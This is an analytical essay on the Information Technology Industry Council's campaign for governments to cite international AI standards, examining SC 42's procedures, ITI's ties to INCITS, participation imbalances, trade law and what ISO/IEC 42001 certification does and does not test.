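# The Information Technology Industry Council's case for international AI standards

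## ITI and the bodies that write AI standards

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association of large technology companies, based in Washington, D.C. Since at least 2019 it has urged governments to base their rules for artificial intelligence on voluntary international standards, above all those of the committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), rather than write their own technical requirements. ITI (2019) made this case to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement research, which had asked for comments on AI standards. It advised NIST to work within existing international bodies. It also argued that governments should limit mandatory requirements in favour of voluntary adoption and "self-attestation", in which a supplier vouches for its own compliance.

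ITI dates from 1916. Its members include Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel, according to Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). ITI counted "over 65" member companies in June 2019 and 80 in August 2021. It still had 80 in June 2026, when Mike Flynn, an ITI senior vice president, testified before the US Senate's banking committee. *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026) describes members at every layer of the industry: chip designers, frontier AI laboratories, cloud providers and application developers. They are headquartered in the United States, Europe and Asia, so an AI rule in any large market is likely to affect some of them. In a letter on economic security, ITI (2025) called itself "consensus-driven" and presented its views as those of the membership collectively, not of any one company.

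The members also fund ITI. It took in $22.2 million in the year to November 2024, up from $16.9 million five years earlier, and none of it came from donations, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Information Technology Industry Council Ltd*. Membership dues made up $17.3 million, or 78%, of the 2024 total, according to AssociationExecs' *Information Technology Industry Council*. In its *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships*, the consulting firm Accenture reported ITI dues of $250,000 and counted 18% of that as lobbying.

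### Standards, regulations and the laws that join them

A voluntary consensus standard is a technical document that interested parties agree on in an open process. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it, though a company that ignores it may lose customers who wanted to see it followed. A technical regulation is a legally binding government rule that sets requirements for a product or service.

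The distinction between a voluntary standard and a regulation becomes less clear when a law cites the standard. Suppose a statute requires that a machine be safe but leaves the technical detail open. A public authority then publishes a reference to a particular standard, and anyone who follows that standard is presumed to have met the requirement. Other ways of complying remain formally open, but a firm that uses one has to assemble its own proof and persuade an inspector or a court, while its competitor only has to show that it followed the standard. The standard is still voluntary in name, but firms face most of the practical pressure to follow it that a regulation would create.

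The European Union works this way, and ITI has complained about some of the results. In its August 2021 comments to the European Commission, ITI discussed the *James Elliott Construction* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that European standards cited under such laws form part of EU law. It also quoted two legal scholars, Carlo Colombo and Mariolina Eliantonio, who had concluded that such standards amount to "de facto binding rules". ITI insisted that standards should stay voluntary, but it also urged the Commission to avoid specifications of its own where international standards "exist and can be referenced in legislation". ITI therefore accepts laws that rely on standards, and its complaint is largely about who writes the technical details.

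US federal policy already supported ITI's position before the debate about AI began. Circular A-119, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), directs agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in regulation and purchasing instead of standards written for the government alone, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. ITI's 2019 submission encouraged "continued reliance" on the circular. ITI is therefore mostly defending an existing preference in the United States, while it often has to argue for one abroad. The circular addresses where an agency should look for technical content once it has decided to act, but it does not settle whether the agency should regulate AI.

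ITI recommended that NIST concentrate on established bodies such as SC 42's parent committee. It also warned the government against designating any particular forum for AI standards, arguing that industry is best placed to decide which work goes where. The two recommendations are compatible because officials can attend and contribute to a committee while leaving companies to choose the venue.

### How SC 42 works

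The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1. Its AI subcommittee, SC 42, first met in Beijing in April 2018. SC 42's members are countries, each represented by a national standards body, and companies have no seats of their own. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, represents the United States. Participating members vote and are expected to contribute, while observing members follow the work and may comment. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports a membership of 49 participating and 26 observing countries in September 2025, about 15% more than a year before, with developing countries making up a third.

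The national bodies send experts to draft the standards, more than 800 across the committee. They sit in five working groups, which cover foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, applications and computational methods. They also sit in six joint groups with other committees, on subjects such as health care and functional safety. Two of the five working groups' convenors are from Ireland, and the other three are from the United States, Japan and China.

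A project usually starts with a proposal that the national bodies vote on. If it passes, a working group writes a draft, the members send comments, and the group revises the text, often several times, before the decisive ballot on a draft international standard. Each country has one vote. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two parent bodies' shared rules of procedure, the draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

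Writing international AI standards takes time. According to the records of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), the committee set up an advisory group in October 2019 on the idea for ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for how an organisation manages its AI. It accepted a study justifying the project in April 2020 and approved the project plan that October. The standard was published in December 2023, a little over four years after the advisory group was set up.

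The committee meets in plenary twice a year to approve projects and decide how it is organised. Open division there seems to be rare. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) contains 34 items, which members passed unanimously unless otherwise noted. These votes don't necessarily show that members agree easily, since the hard arguments about wording take place earlier, in the working groups and in comments on drafts.

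By September 2025 SC 42 had published 40 documents and had another 61 in progress, 17 of them new that year. The published documents are of different kinds. Of the eight published in the year to September 2025, two are technical reports, which give information but set no requirements. One describes the benefits of AI systems and the other their environmental effects. Two more are technical specifications, which ISO and IEC use for subjects not yet ready for a full standard. These cover explaining the behaviour of AI systems and treating unwanted bias. Only four are full international standards. One gives guidance on assessing the impact of an AI system, two concern data quality, and one sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. A government looking for something to cite in law therefore has well under 40 documents to choose from. The newer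 projects are closer to what regulators tend to ask about, and include a series on testing AI systems and work on incident reporting and the risks of generative AI. In the business plan, the working group on computational methods puts a "potential AGI related topic" five years or more ahead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most tasks.

ANSI is also SC 42's secretariat, a role its international procedures describe as administrative and procedural support. ANSI supplies the committee manager, and the chair, Wael William Diab, is also American. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology*, ANSI holds the secretariat of the parent committee as well. These posts bring knowledge of the process and some influence over the agenda, but not a second vote.

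### INCITS and ITI's two roles

ANSI casts the American vote, but a technical advisory group of interested US organisations decides what that vote will be. ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025) lists the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) as the administrator of the group for JTC 1. INCITS also develops American standards under ANSI's accreditation, and it filed to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as one of them.

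ITI runs INCITS. The INCITS rules of procedure (INCITS, 2021) name ITI as its sponsor and secretariat, and in April 2026 the INCITS *Contacts/Staff* page still listed ITI in both roles, with ITI's street address. ITI's tax filings include an executive vice president for INCITS on ITI's payroll. INCITS therefore looks like part of ITI in its staffing and finances, but it makes decisions through its own board, on which the secretariat sits without a vote.

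A committee named INCITS/Artificial Intelligence develops US positions on SC 42 documents. INCITS admits any organisation or individual that signs a membership agreement and pays the fees. Everyone present may discuss a US position, but only organisations that qualify as US "national interested parties" may vote on it, with one vote for each business. The INCITS Executive Board must approve the committee's work and also appoints its chair. These details come from the 2021 rules and may have changed, because INCITS was taking comments on a revised draft until 2 January 2026, according to its *Announcements*.

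As a condition of accreditation, ANSI requires that no single company or category of interest dominate the board. The usual test is that no category holds a majority, or more than a third where the standards concern safety. This safeguard has two weaknesses. INCITS sorts technology producers into three categories (hardware, software, and firms that make both) and puts distributors and service providers in two others, so suppliers could fill most of the seats without any one category reaching half. And INCITS has to test for dominance only if an affected party complains in writing.

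The officers listed on INCITS's *AI* page in 2024 came from Google, Microsoft, Accenture and CertientAI. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed IBM, Intel and Nvidia among the participants, along with the hospital and insurance group Kaiser Permanente, the tractor maker John Deere and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Google, Intel and Accenture all belong to ITI, but the committee also draws from outside ITI's membership and includes buyers of AI as well as sellers.

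How much INCITS earns for ITI is harder to establish. NIST paid about $50,800 for its 2026 membership, according to the contract record in Federal Compass' *INCITS 2026 Annual Standards Organization Membership*. INCITS's *DPP Membership Fees* lists fees for one committee outside AI, ranging from $2,500 for consumer groups, universities and charities to $8,500 for government bodies and companies with revenue above $10 million. Organisations can apply for a waiver. ANSI's online shop also sells the standards, according to ANSI's *InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards* page, but how much of the price reaches INCITS is not public. The published breakdown of ITI's revenue has no line for INCITS, but it includes $1.28 million in "service fees", and INCITS's rules use the term "service fee" for what members pay. The matching term suggests, but does not establish, that this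 line, about 6% of ITI's revenue, is INCITS income.

ITI therefore has a financial interest in the advice it gives. The more governments rely on SC 42's standards, the more reason American organisations, including the government, have to help shape them, which they do by joining INCITS and paying ITI. In 2019 ITI told NIST that federal officials "can and should participate" in SC 42 and similar bodies. The submission explained ANSI's part in the committee but did not mention INCITS. Seven years later NIST announced that it would buy its 2027 INCITS membership, including a place on the AI committee, from ITI without seeking other bids because, according to NIST's *Sole Source Membership Procurement* (2026), nobody else sells it.

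The fees are probably the smaller part of this interest. When an agency writes a technical regulation, ITI's members can only comment before the agency decides, whereas engineers from the same companies can help draft an SC 42 standard and vote on the American position. A trade association would be expected to prefer the second arrangement, and it is not improper for ITI to say so, particularly since INCITS names its sponsor on its website. But because ITI is a party to the process, its assurances that the process is open and balanced need support from elsewhere, even though its preference does not show that its advice is bad. ITI's members also have limited influence over the result, since a position they win support for in Washington goes to SC 42 as one vote among 49.

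## The argument for international standards, premise by premise

ITI made its case for international AI standards in three submissions to NIST. It sent two in June and July 2019, while the agency was planning the federal government's part in AI standards, and the third in February 2024, after an executive order on AI had given the agency new tasks. ITI never set the case out as a formal argument, but its advice depends on four claims:

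1. Industry experts in open standards bodies write better technical rules than governments do.
2. Shared standards cut costs and trade barriers.
3. The process keeps any company or country from gaining a strategic advantage.
4. Governments should therefore cite international standards in their own rules.

Lower costs alone would not support the conclusion. A standard can be cheap to follow but protect people poorly or favour the firms that wrote it, and a government that cited it would give those faults legal force.

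### Who should write the technical rules

ITI prefers standards bodies mainly because of their expertise. It told NIST in June 2019 that leadership in technology comes from industry, with government as an active participant and a large customer. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wilson (2020) argued on ITI's behalf that officials may not know a technology well enough to pick the right standards, or may fail to keep up with new ones. ITI also sees a role for government experts, and in its 2024 submission it named NIST's experts among those who should lead the work.

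However, open membership does not guarantee expertise. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares SC 42 with the government institutes that test advanced AI models, and concludes that SC 42's members mostly lack deep technical knowledge of AI because they are general standards organisations. This criticism applies more to the national bodies than to the experts they send.

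A more serious objection is that AI standards also settle questions of rights and fairness, on which engineers have no special authority. The digital-rights network EDRi and its consumer and disability partners called fundamental rights "clearly beyond the expertise and remit" of Europe's standards bodies in *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, a paper on the draft EU AI Act. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) showed how a formula can contain a political choice in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. In an invented example, one face-recognition system makes errors on 1% of people in three groups and 9% in a fourth, while a rival makes errors on 3% in all four. Both average 3% across the groups, so a standard that scored systems by their average would rate them equally. Comparing the best-served group with the worst-served would separate them, though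 small changes in the test can swing that kind of measure. Choosing between these formulas therefore means deciding how much the fourth group's errors matter.

ITI addressed this in June 2019, when it told governments to distinguish the broad concepts in legislation from voluntary technical standards. Under that division, a legislature decides what fairness requires and a standard explains how to measure it. Gornet and Maxwell take a similar position. They would let standards define measures, vocabulary and procedures, but not choose which definition of fairness applies to a given use or how much unfairness is acceptable. EDRi would likewise confine standards to technical performance, documentation and process, so there is more agreement on this point than the tone of the debate suggests.

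But legislators often leave their half of the work undone. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires the risk that remains after precautions to be "acceptable" but does not define how much risk that is. The people drafting the standard may well have to decide. ITI also blurred its own distinction within weeks. Its *Response to Draft “Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards”* (2019), sent that July, complained that NIST's plan did not mention standards work on the ethical uses of AI, and asked for federal involvement so that "inappropriate or inconsistent positions on AI ethics" would not hamper the technology.

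*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that standards bodies have so far tended to confine rights and ethics to technical reports rather than requirements, partly because critics doubt the bodies' democratic legitimacy. This keeps standards bodies out of political decisions, but leaves governments with little to cite when they need a rule on discrimination.

Who takes part in writing standards matters more when the standards affect rights. The fullest count of participants is in *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying. It identified 143 people on JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for the AI Act. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%, while 13 (9%) came from civil society.

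These figures are rough. The group found most of the names on LinkedIn, where company staff and consultants may advertise such work more than others do. The European Commission said the committee had more than 200 experts, but the committee's chair later said it had over 1,000, according to SESEC's *CEN-CENELEC JTC21 Involved in 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC)*. The sample could therefore be most of the committee or about a seventh of it. Published membership lists for national committees are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. Civil society had two of the 89 members of Britain's AI committee, and industry had 30 of the 52 in the Netherlands.

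There is less evidence about the international level, and it is older. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a 2004 survey of ISO as a whole, in which non-governmental organisations made up 3% of participants. Gornet and Maxwell point out that associations of consumers, workers and small businesses have no official right to take part in ISO and IEC work. They can apply through a national body, and in the United States INCITS admits anyone who pays, so the obstacle is mostly time and money. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the European committee's documents.

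The Commission defended the industry majority as "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said that civil society was better represented than in work on other safety laws. Its officials also follow the drafting much more closely than usual (European Commission, 2025). These are reasonable answers for Europe, but SC 42 has no equivalent public authority that requested its standards and can reject them.

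ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies, responded to such criticism in the Seoul Statement of 2 December 2025. They committed to including "socio-technical dimensions" in standards, deepening their understanding of how standards and human rights interact, strengthening an inclusive community of participants, and working with the private sector on training. The full text, in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), adds that developers of AI standards should consider human rights throughout the life of a system.

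The statement makes it harder to argue that AI standards are purely technical, since the bodies that publish them now accept that rights are involved. It does little about participation, because it creates no seats, votes or funding for civil society and describes the existing process as already inclusive. In *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*, delivered at the same summit, the Council of Europe's speaker presented the Council's AI treaty as a legal and ethical foundation on which standards may rest. This is close to the distinction ITI drew in June 2019, and it works only where a country has such law.

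### What shared standards save

ITI (2024) told NIST that global technical standards reduce barriers to market access, allow economies of scale and give trading partners a common vocabulary. It added that nearly all its members operate globally, and that consistency between countries can lower the cost of complying with several risk-management regimes.

Suppose a supplier sells software for screening job applicants in five countries, each of which requires its own $40,000 audit. The supplier pays $200,000 in total. If all five countries instead accepted one audit against a shared standard, with that audit costing $60,000 because it covers more ground and each country adding a $10,000 local check, the total would fall to $110,000, a saving of 45%.

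The saving depends on the cost of local checks and the number of countries. If the local checks cost $28,000 each, the saving disappears (60,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 200,000). A supplier in two countries pays $80,000 under either system, and one that sells only at home pays $70,000 under the shared system instead of $40,000. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties similarly argued to Corporate Europe Observatory that internationally compatible standards are most useful to companies in several jurisdictions and less useful to small firms. The saving also requires each authority to accept the shared audit, and five countries could adopt an identical text but still insist on their own auditors.

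None of ITI's three submissions estimates the actual saving. Wilson's testimony comes closest to offering evidence. It describes two national standards that China promoted, one for Wi-Fi security and one for 3G mobile networks. Both proved incompatible with global technology, and China's insistence on its 3G standard slowed its move to 4G. These cases show that a separate standard can harm even the country that adopts it. But phones and networks have to connect with each other, whereas two countries' audits of a hiring tool do not. Different audit rules mostly lead to duplicated work, and there may be a lot of it, but the telecommunications cases don't show how much.

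Trade law gives ITI's advice firmer support, although the three submissions do not cite the relevant rule. Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), covers cases where a government needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete. The government must use that standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for its regulation. The text in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* makes an exception for standards that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for achieving the regulation's legitimate aims, for example because of fundamental differences of climate or geography or fundamental technological problems.

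The exception could matter a good deal for AI. Neither its examples nor the agreement's list of legitimate objectives, which includes national security, is exhaustive. A government whose law protects individuals could argue that a standard written to protect the organisation using AI serves a different purpose. The European Commission has already drawn that contrast between the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. A trade panel might not accept the argument, but the rule clearly does not oblige a government to adopt a standard just because it is international.

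The rule also applies only where a relevant standard exists or is nearly complete. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers products, but much AI reaches customers as an online service, so Article 2.4 would fit AI inside a medical device or a car more easily than a chatbot on a website.

### Whether the process prevents strategic advantage

ITI's claim about fairness was the boldest of the four. In June 2019 it wrote that all international standards organisations follow the WTO's Code of Good Practice, an annex to the same agreement, and that the code's processes "prevent any one company (or country) from gaining a strategic advantage".

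The code only weakly supports that. According to the text in USITO's *Key ICT Policy Principles*, national, local and regional standards bodies may accept it, but the list does not mention worldwide bodies such as ISO. An international body may still follow the code in practice, but the code's main rules tell standards bodies to treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones and to avoid unnecessary obstacles to trade. A company could still gain from having more engineers at standards meetings without breaking either rule.

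The evidence on countries is fairly favourable to ITI. Most of the concern in Washington is about China, but Sheehan and Feldgoise's *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023) found that Chinese manipulation of standards bodies appeared to be rare and largely unsuccessful. They read submissions to NIST from fifteen US private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations. One described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two others asserted that the concern existed. They warn that some respondents may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction at home, but American standards professionals they spoke to gave them the same picture. China ranked sixth in ISO secretariats in 2021, with 69.

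CIRA's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), a study for NIST, likewise found no country as dominant in ISO as China is in ITU's standards arm. It also reported that international standards bodies publish too little about participation to measure trends well.

China has since set itself larger goals. SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reported that China's national counterpart to SC 42 planned to submit more proposals, take leadership roles in AI governance and trustworthiness, and turn Chinese standards into international ones. When SC 42's parent committee met in Chengdu in November 2025, China sent 29 experts to a meeting of just over 100 delegates, according to SESEC. But China was the host, and its delegation had one vote regardless of size. ITIF's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023), from a Washington think tank,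 cautions that counts of Chinese submissions are a poor measure of influence. Subsidies explain some of the volume. Wilson told the commission that Chinese participants sometimes split one contribution into many to collect more government rewards.

Giving each country one vote does much less to restrain companies. A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to share a line manager. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations to the European committee, although a delegation's leader has to present the position that the national body agreed. In SC 42 itself, Corporate Europe Observatory found convenors from Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia. It also looked at seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor,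 and six of the editors represented companies. A person's nationality can be a poor guide to their interests. The group described SC 42's chair, an American, as a vice-president in Huawei's research arm.

ITI has never claimed that all participants have equal influence. Wilson testified that US and multinational companies were widely regarded as the most influential participants in information technology standards, and credited their expertise, knowledge of the rules, good contributions and consistent attendance. Much of this influence is probably earned, but consistent attendance also costs money that smaller participants don't have.

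ITI also denied in June 2019 that whoever proposes a standard first gains a "first-mover advantage", but Sheehan and Feldgoise observe that the people who write early drafts often have an outsized effect on the final text. According to Shrishak, a company that already has an internal policy offers it as a starting point, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. Wong similarly argues in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that countries that set standards can secure a lasting edge for their companies.

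The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than ITI made. The procedures make it hard for any one company or country to force through a standard that most others oppose, but they do not stop well-staffed firms from starting with an advantage.

### Citing standards without mandating one

In 2024 ITI asked the US government to encourage other countries to "rely on and reference international standards in relevant policies and regulations". It was warier in July 2019, when it accepted that governments may base technical regulations on standards, but only "under certain, limited circumstances", and warned that requiring one specific standard could exclude better options, limit competition and raise costs. It also complained that procurement officers too often cited standards they did not understand. It proposed that agencies ask for alignment with a range of standards, preferably international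 ones.

The two positions are compatible if a government lists several acceptable standards and lets suppliers choose among them. Wilson described roughly this approach in the US, where regulators may decide that more than one standard satisfies a requirement. She contrasted this with the EU, which gives a presumption of conformity to a single European standard.

Countries can accept a range of standards without losing the savings from shared rules. In the invented example, if each of the five countries accepted three standards, the supplier would still need only one main audit as long as one standard was on all five lists. But suppliers would then have a strong reason to choose that standard, and it could become the one everybody uses in practice. ITI's advice would slow this tendency but not eliminate it.

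There is a deeper conflict between citing standards in law and trusting the process to restrain powerful participants. Sheehan and Feldgoise consider standards' non-binding status the most important protection against manipulation, because companies can ignore a bad standard. Once a law cites a standard, ignoring it becomes harder. Wilson herself said that standards are "effectively rendered mandatory by their reference in regulation". The more ITI persuades governments to cite SC 42's work, the weaker this protection becomes and the more it matters who wrote the text.

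Governments can replace some of the lost protection by checking a standard before they cite it, adopting only the parts that suit their purpose and accepting other proof of compliance. This takes officials who understand the subject, so standards bodies cannot substitute for a government's own expertise. The public also needs access to the text of the standards. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) reports that buying the fourteen AI standards ISO had produced by the summer of 2022 cost about $2,500.

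### From "winning the race" to US leadership

ITI's tone changed between 2019 and 2024. In June 2019 it warned against premature standards, urged governments to "resist initiatives to speed up the standards process", and criticised talk of "winning the AI standards race". In July it wrote that nobody should treat standardisation as a venue for national advantage. By February 2024 it wanted the United States to lead international discussions of AI standards. It asked NIST to put more resources into SC 42's parent committee and to contribute its own frameworks there, partly to support the national strategy of "increasing U.S. participation and leadership". It also asked for faster visas, so that more foreign experts could attend meetings in the United States.

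ITI had made similar requests before. In June 2019 it asked for steady federal participation and competent committee leadership. In July it proposed a federal board to coordinate work on AI standards, and noted that tight budgets often limited what agencies could contribute. At the time, it defined leadership as the ability to build consensus, ensure quality and get standards adopted, and explicitly not as the number of posts held. A request for more staff and money is consistent with that definition.

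ITI also kept part of its warning about premature standards. In 2019 it said that industry needed standards for basic concepts and management practices, even though the technology was too young for many technical standards. In 2024 it cautioned that NIST's guidance on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, should not "prematurely lock organizations into one set of practices". ITI has not supplied a test for when a technology is ready for standards, so the warning can be used to justify delay at almost any stage.

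ITI's positions on national advantage are harder to reconcile. Even in June 2019, ITI measured success partly by how much new work US industry had started and how far others accepted its contributions. In 2024 it reported that its members already used NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), and urged the agency to offer its work as material for international standards. If other countries accepted that work, those members would have less to change than competitors that had built their programmes on other frameworks. This is the kind of head start that ITI had said the process does not give, although ITI's reason for the proposal was consistency across borders, which could benefit other countries too.

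Timing is a more practical problem for ITI's advice. ITI acknowledged in 2024 that globally recognised standards did not yet exist for every category in the NIST AI RMF, and that organisations still needed guidance on setting risk thresholds. A government that wants to act before a suitable international standard is ready has none to cite, and the WTO's rule does not require it to wait. ITI's 2019 advice against speeding up the process would prolong the wait for standards. The extra staff and money ITI requested in 2024 could shorten it without weakening the consensus rules.

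## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and what ITI asks of it

ISO/IEC 42001 is one of the few SC 42 standards that a government could cite today and expect companies to prove they follow, because an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. It is a management system standard, so its requirements cover how an organisation runs its AI work, not how well its AI performs. The main text has seven clauses of requirements, and an annex adds 38 controls, which are measures for managing risks, such as logging what a system does or recording where its data came from. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged as India's national standard.

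### From scope to certificate

Suppose a firm with 60 employees sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a large customer wants to see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before renewing its contract.

The firm begins by setting the scope of its management system. It works out its role (here it both develops and provides the tool), identifies who has a stake in the tool, such as employers, applicants and regulators, and decides which of their requirements the system will address. It then documents what the system covers, which might include the ranking tool but not a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. A larger company could include only one division, so a certificate means little to a customer who hasn't checked what it covers.

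Top management then adopts an AI policy, which must include commitments to meet "applicable requirements" and to keep improving the management system. Management also assigns responsibilities, provides resources and makes sure the people doing the work are competent.

The next step is risk assessment. The firm sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It identifies what could go wrong, assesses the consequences for itself, individuals and society, and estimates the likelihood where it can. One risk is that the tool has learned from past hiring decisions to rank women lower. The firm compares each risk with its criteria and decides which to deal with first.

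The firm also carries out an impact assessment of how the tool's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and society. For example, an employer might reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. The firm must consider the findings in its risk assessment, but it largely decides which outsiders see them. SC 42's detailed guidance on impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, came out in May 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), 17 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest adopters had to manage with shorter guidance.

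The firm now chooses its controls and compares them with the 38 in the annex, to check that it has not missed any it needs. It records its choices in a "statement of applicability", with a reason for each control it includes or leaves out. It does not have to use every control in the annex, and it can design its own. Management approves the plan and accepts whatever risk remains.

Once the system is running, the firm repeats its assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. It also conducts internal audits, and top management reviews the results. If an audit finds that engineers released an update without running the bias test, the firm has to correct the problem, look for its cause, check for similar failures elsewhere and review whether the correction worked.

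The firm needs an outside auditor only at that point. BSI (2025), the British standards body, also sells certification and offers an optional assessment before the audit to find gaps. If the firm passes the audit, BSI issues a certificate, and the firm must then keep the system working.

### What the auditor does not test

The auditor compares the firm's management system with the standard by reading the scope, policy, risk criteria and statement of applicability, and looking for evidence that staff follow them, such as test records and notes of management reviews. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the auditor to run the tool on a set of applications and measure its errors.

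The control on testing, for example, requires the firm to define its own tests and the criteria for using them. The accompanying guidance mentions "acceptable error rates" but does not give any. Suppose the firm allows a gap of up to ten percentage points between the shares of men and women that its tool shortlists. The tool shortlists 30% of men and 22% of women, a gap of eight points, so it passes. A competitor allows only three points and measures a gap of four, so its tool fails even though it shortlists men and women at more similar rates.

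An auditor could ask how the firm arrived at ten points, since its risk assessment has to consider harm to applicants. But the standard gives no figure that would let the auditor rule that ten is too many. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the standard "light on detail" for this reason. According to the article, the standard will probably suit organisations already developing their own frameworks better than those that want a complete template.

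An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not prove safety, but the process it certifies still has some value. A firm that has never measured the gap between men and women is unlikely to narrow it, and the standard pushes the firm to decide who will measure it and how. The records would also help a regulator or court find out later what the firm knew. It would be hard to set numerical limits in a standard that applies to hospitals, banks and food producers as well as recruiters.

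The certificate cannot replace a test of the tool, though, and it does not settle whether the firm complies with the law. A test on real or realistic applications might find a large gap between groups at a certified firm, or a small one at a firm with no certificate. A regulator or court decides whether the gap is unlawful under its country's discrimination rules. The firm must promise in its policy to comply with applicable law, and an auditor confirms that the promise exists and that the firm has a way of acting on it, but does not rule on whether the tool is legal. Whether the standard can satisfy the EU's AI Act is a separate dispute.

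SC 42 keeps the first two jobs separate in its drafting. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology* (2024), a June draft of ISO/IEC 42007, is a guide to designing assessment schemes for AI. It treats product certification and management system certification as separate components that a scheme may combine. A government worried about hiring tools could therefore require both an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a bias test with a limit it sets itself.

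ISO/IEC 42001 can save only a limited amount of money, because countries that accept the same certificate can each still require their own test of the AI system. The standard supports ITI's argument better where governments want to regulate how companies are organised than where they want to regulate what a system does.

### What ITI has said about the standard

ITI endorsed ISO/IEC 42001 by name in one sentence of its letter to NIST of 2 February 2024. It wrote that the standard "provides a certifiable AIMS framework" (AIMS stands for AI management system) in which organisations can develop and deploy AI "as part of an AI assurance ecosystem". The sentence comes in a passage about NIST's planned guidance on generative AI. ITI encouraged the agency to use international standards where possible, and otherwise to work with stakeholders on crosswalks to the relevant standards. It accepted that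 complete harmonisation was probably not achievable, and asked NIST to align with other frameworks "where appropriate".

This support is fairly mild, since ITI does not ask NIST in the letter to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 or ask any government to make it compulsory. A general certification requirement would also conflict with ITI's view, in the same letter, that the scope of audits, assessments and certifications should depend on risk and context. ITI said only that such measures "can play a role" in building trust, sharing information and changing how organisations work. In its 2022 comments to NIST, it had distinguished AI that affects people, such as hiring systems, from AI that finds defects on a factory floor. By that distinction, an outside audit might be reasonable for a hiring system but excessive for a defect detector.

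The letter also shows that ITI did not think ISO/IEC 42001 was enough on its own. Two months after the standard was published, ITI said that assessors would benefit from more globally recognised standards with specific requirements to check against. It welcomed ISO/IEC 42005 as a useful starting point for impact assessments and cited it as a 2023 standard, although the first edition was still 15 months away and governments had no finished text to cite.

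Accounts of ITI's later work do not show it promoting ISO/IEC 42001. In July 2024 ITI released an AI Accountability Framework with seven baseline practices for companies. Burgan, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, described the practices without mentioning the standard. Several of them have close counterparts in the standard, including continuous risk and impact assessment, documentation for others in the supply chain, and staff training. Another practice, that companies should test frontier models for vulnerabilities before release, is more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 42001.

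On 30 January 2026 ITI commented on NIST's draft guidance for applying its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. InsuranceNewsNet's *Tech group seeks additional context addressing AI risks in CSF 2.0* (2026) reports that ITI suggested ISO standards among the possible references, but it does not name ISO/IEC 42001 either. News reports often leave out the numbers of standards, so these omissions are weak evidence of what ITI's own documents contain. Still, the 2024 sentence is ITI's clearest known endorsement of ISO/IEC 42001, and it would be wrong to describe the standard as the centre of ITI's campaign.

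### The NIST framework and its crosswalks

The NIST AI RMF, released in January 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "Map" covers the setting in which a system operates and the risks that arise there, "Measure" covers the analysis of those risks, and "Manage" covers the response to them. NIST (2026) distinguishes the voluntary guidelines that agencies write from consensus standards. The AI RMF is one of these guidelines and describes outcomes that organisations can reach in different ways. ISO/IEC 42001 covers many of the same topics, but as requirements that an auditor can check.

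ITI commented on two drafts of the AI RMF in 2022, when ISO/IEC 42001 was still in development, and did not mention that standard in either comment. Its main concern was ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance standard on AI risk management that was closer to publication. In April, ITI (2022) urged NIST to use the international standards' terms or, failing that, to map its own terms to them. It offered a rough mapping, in which "Measure" corresponded to risk assessment and "Manage" to risk treatment. It warned that without such links, industry and government would find the framework difficult to understand and apply.

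NIST was reluctant to build on unfinished standards. In its comments on the second draft, ITI replied that texts in the last two drafting stages were stable enough to align with. As in 2024, ITI preferred alignment and treated a crosswalk as the fallback.

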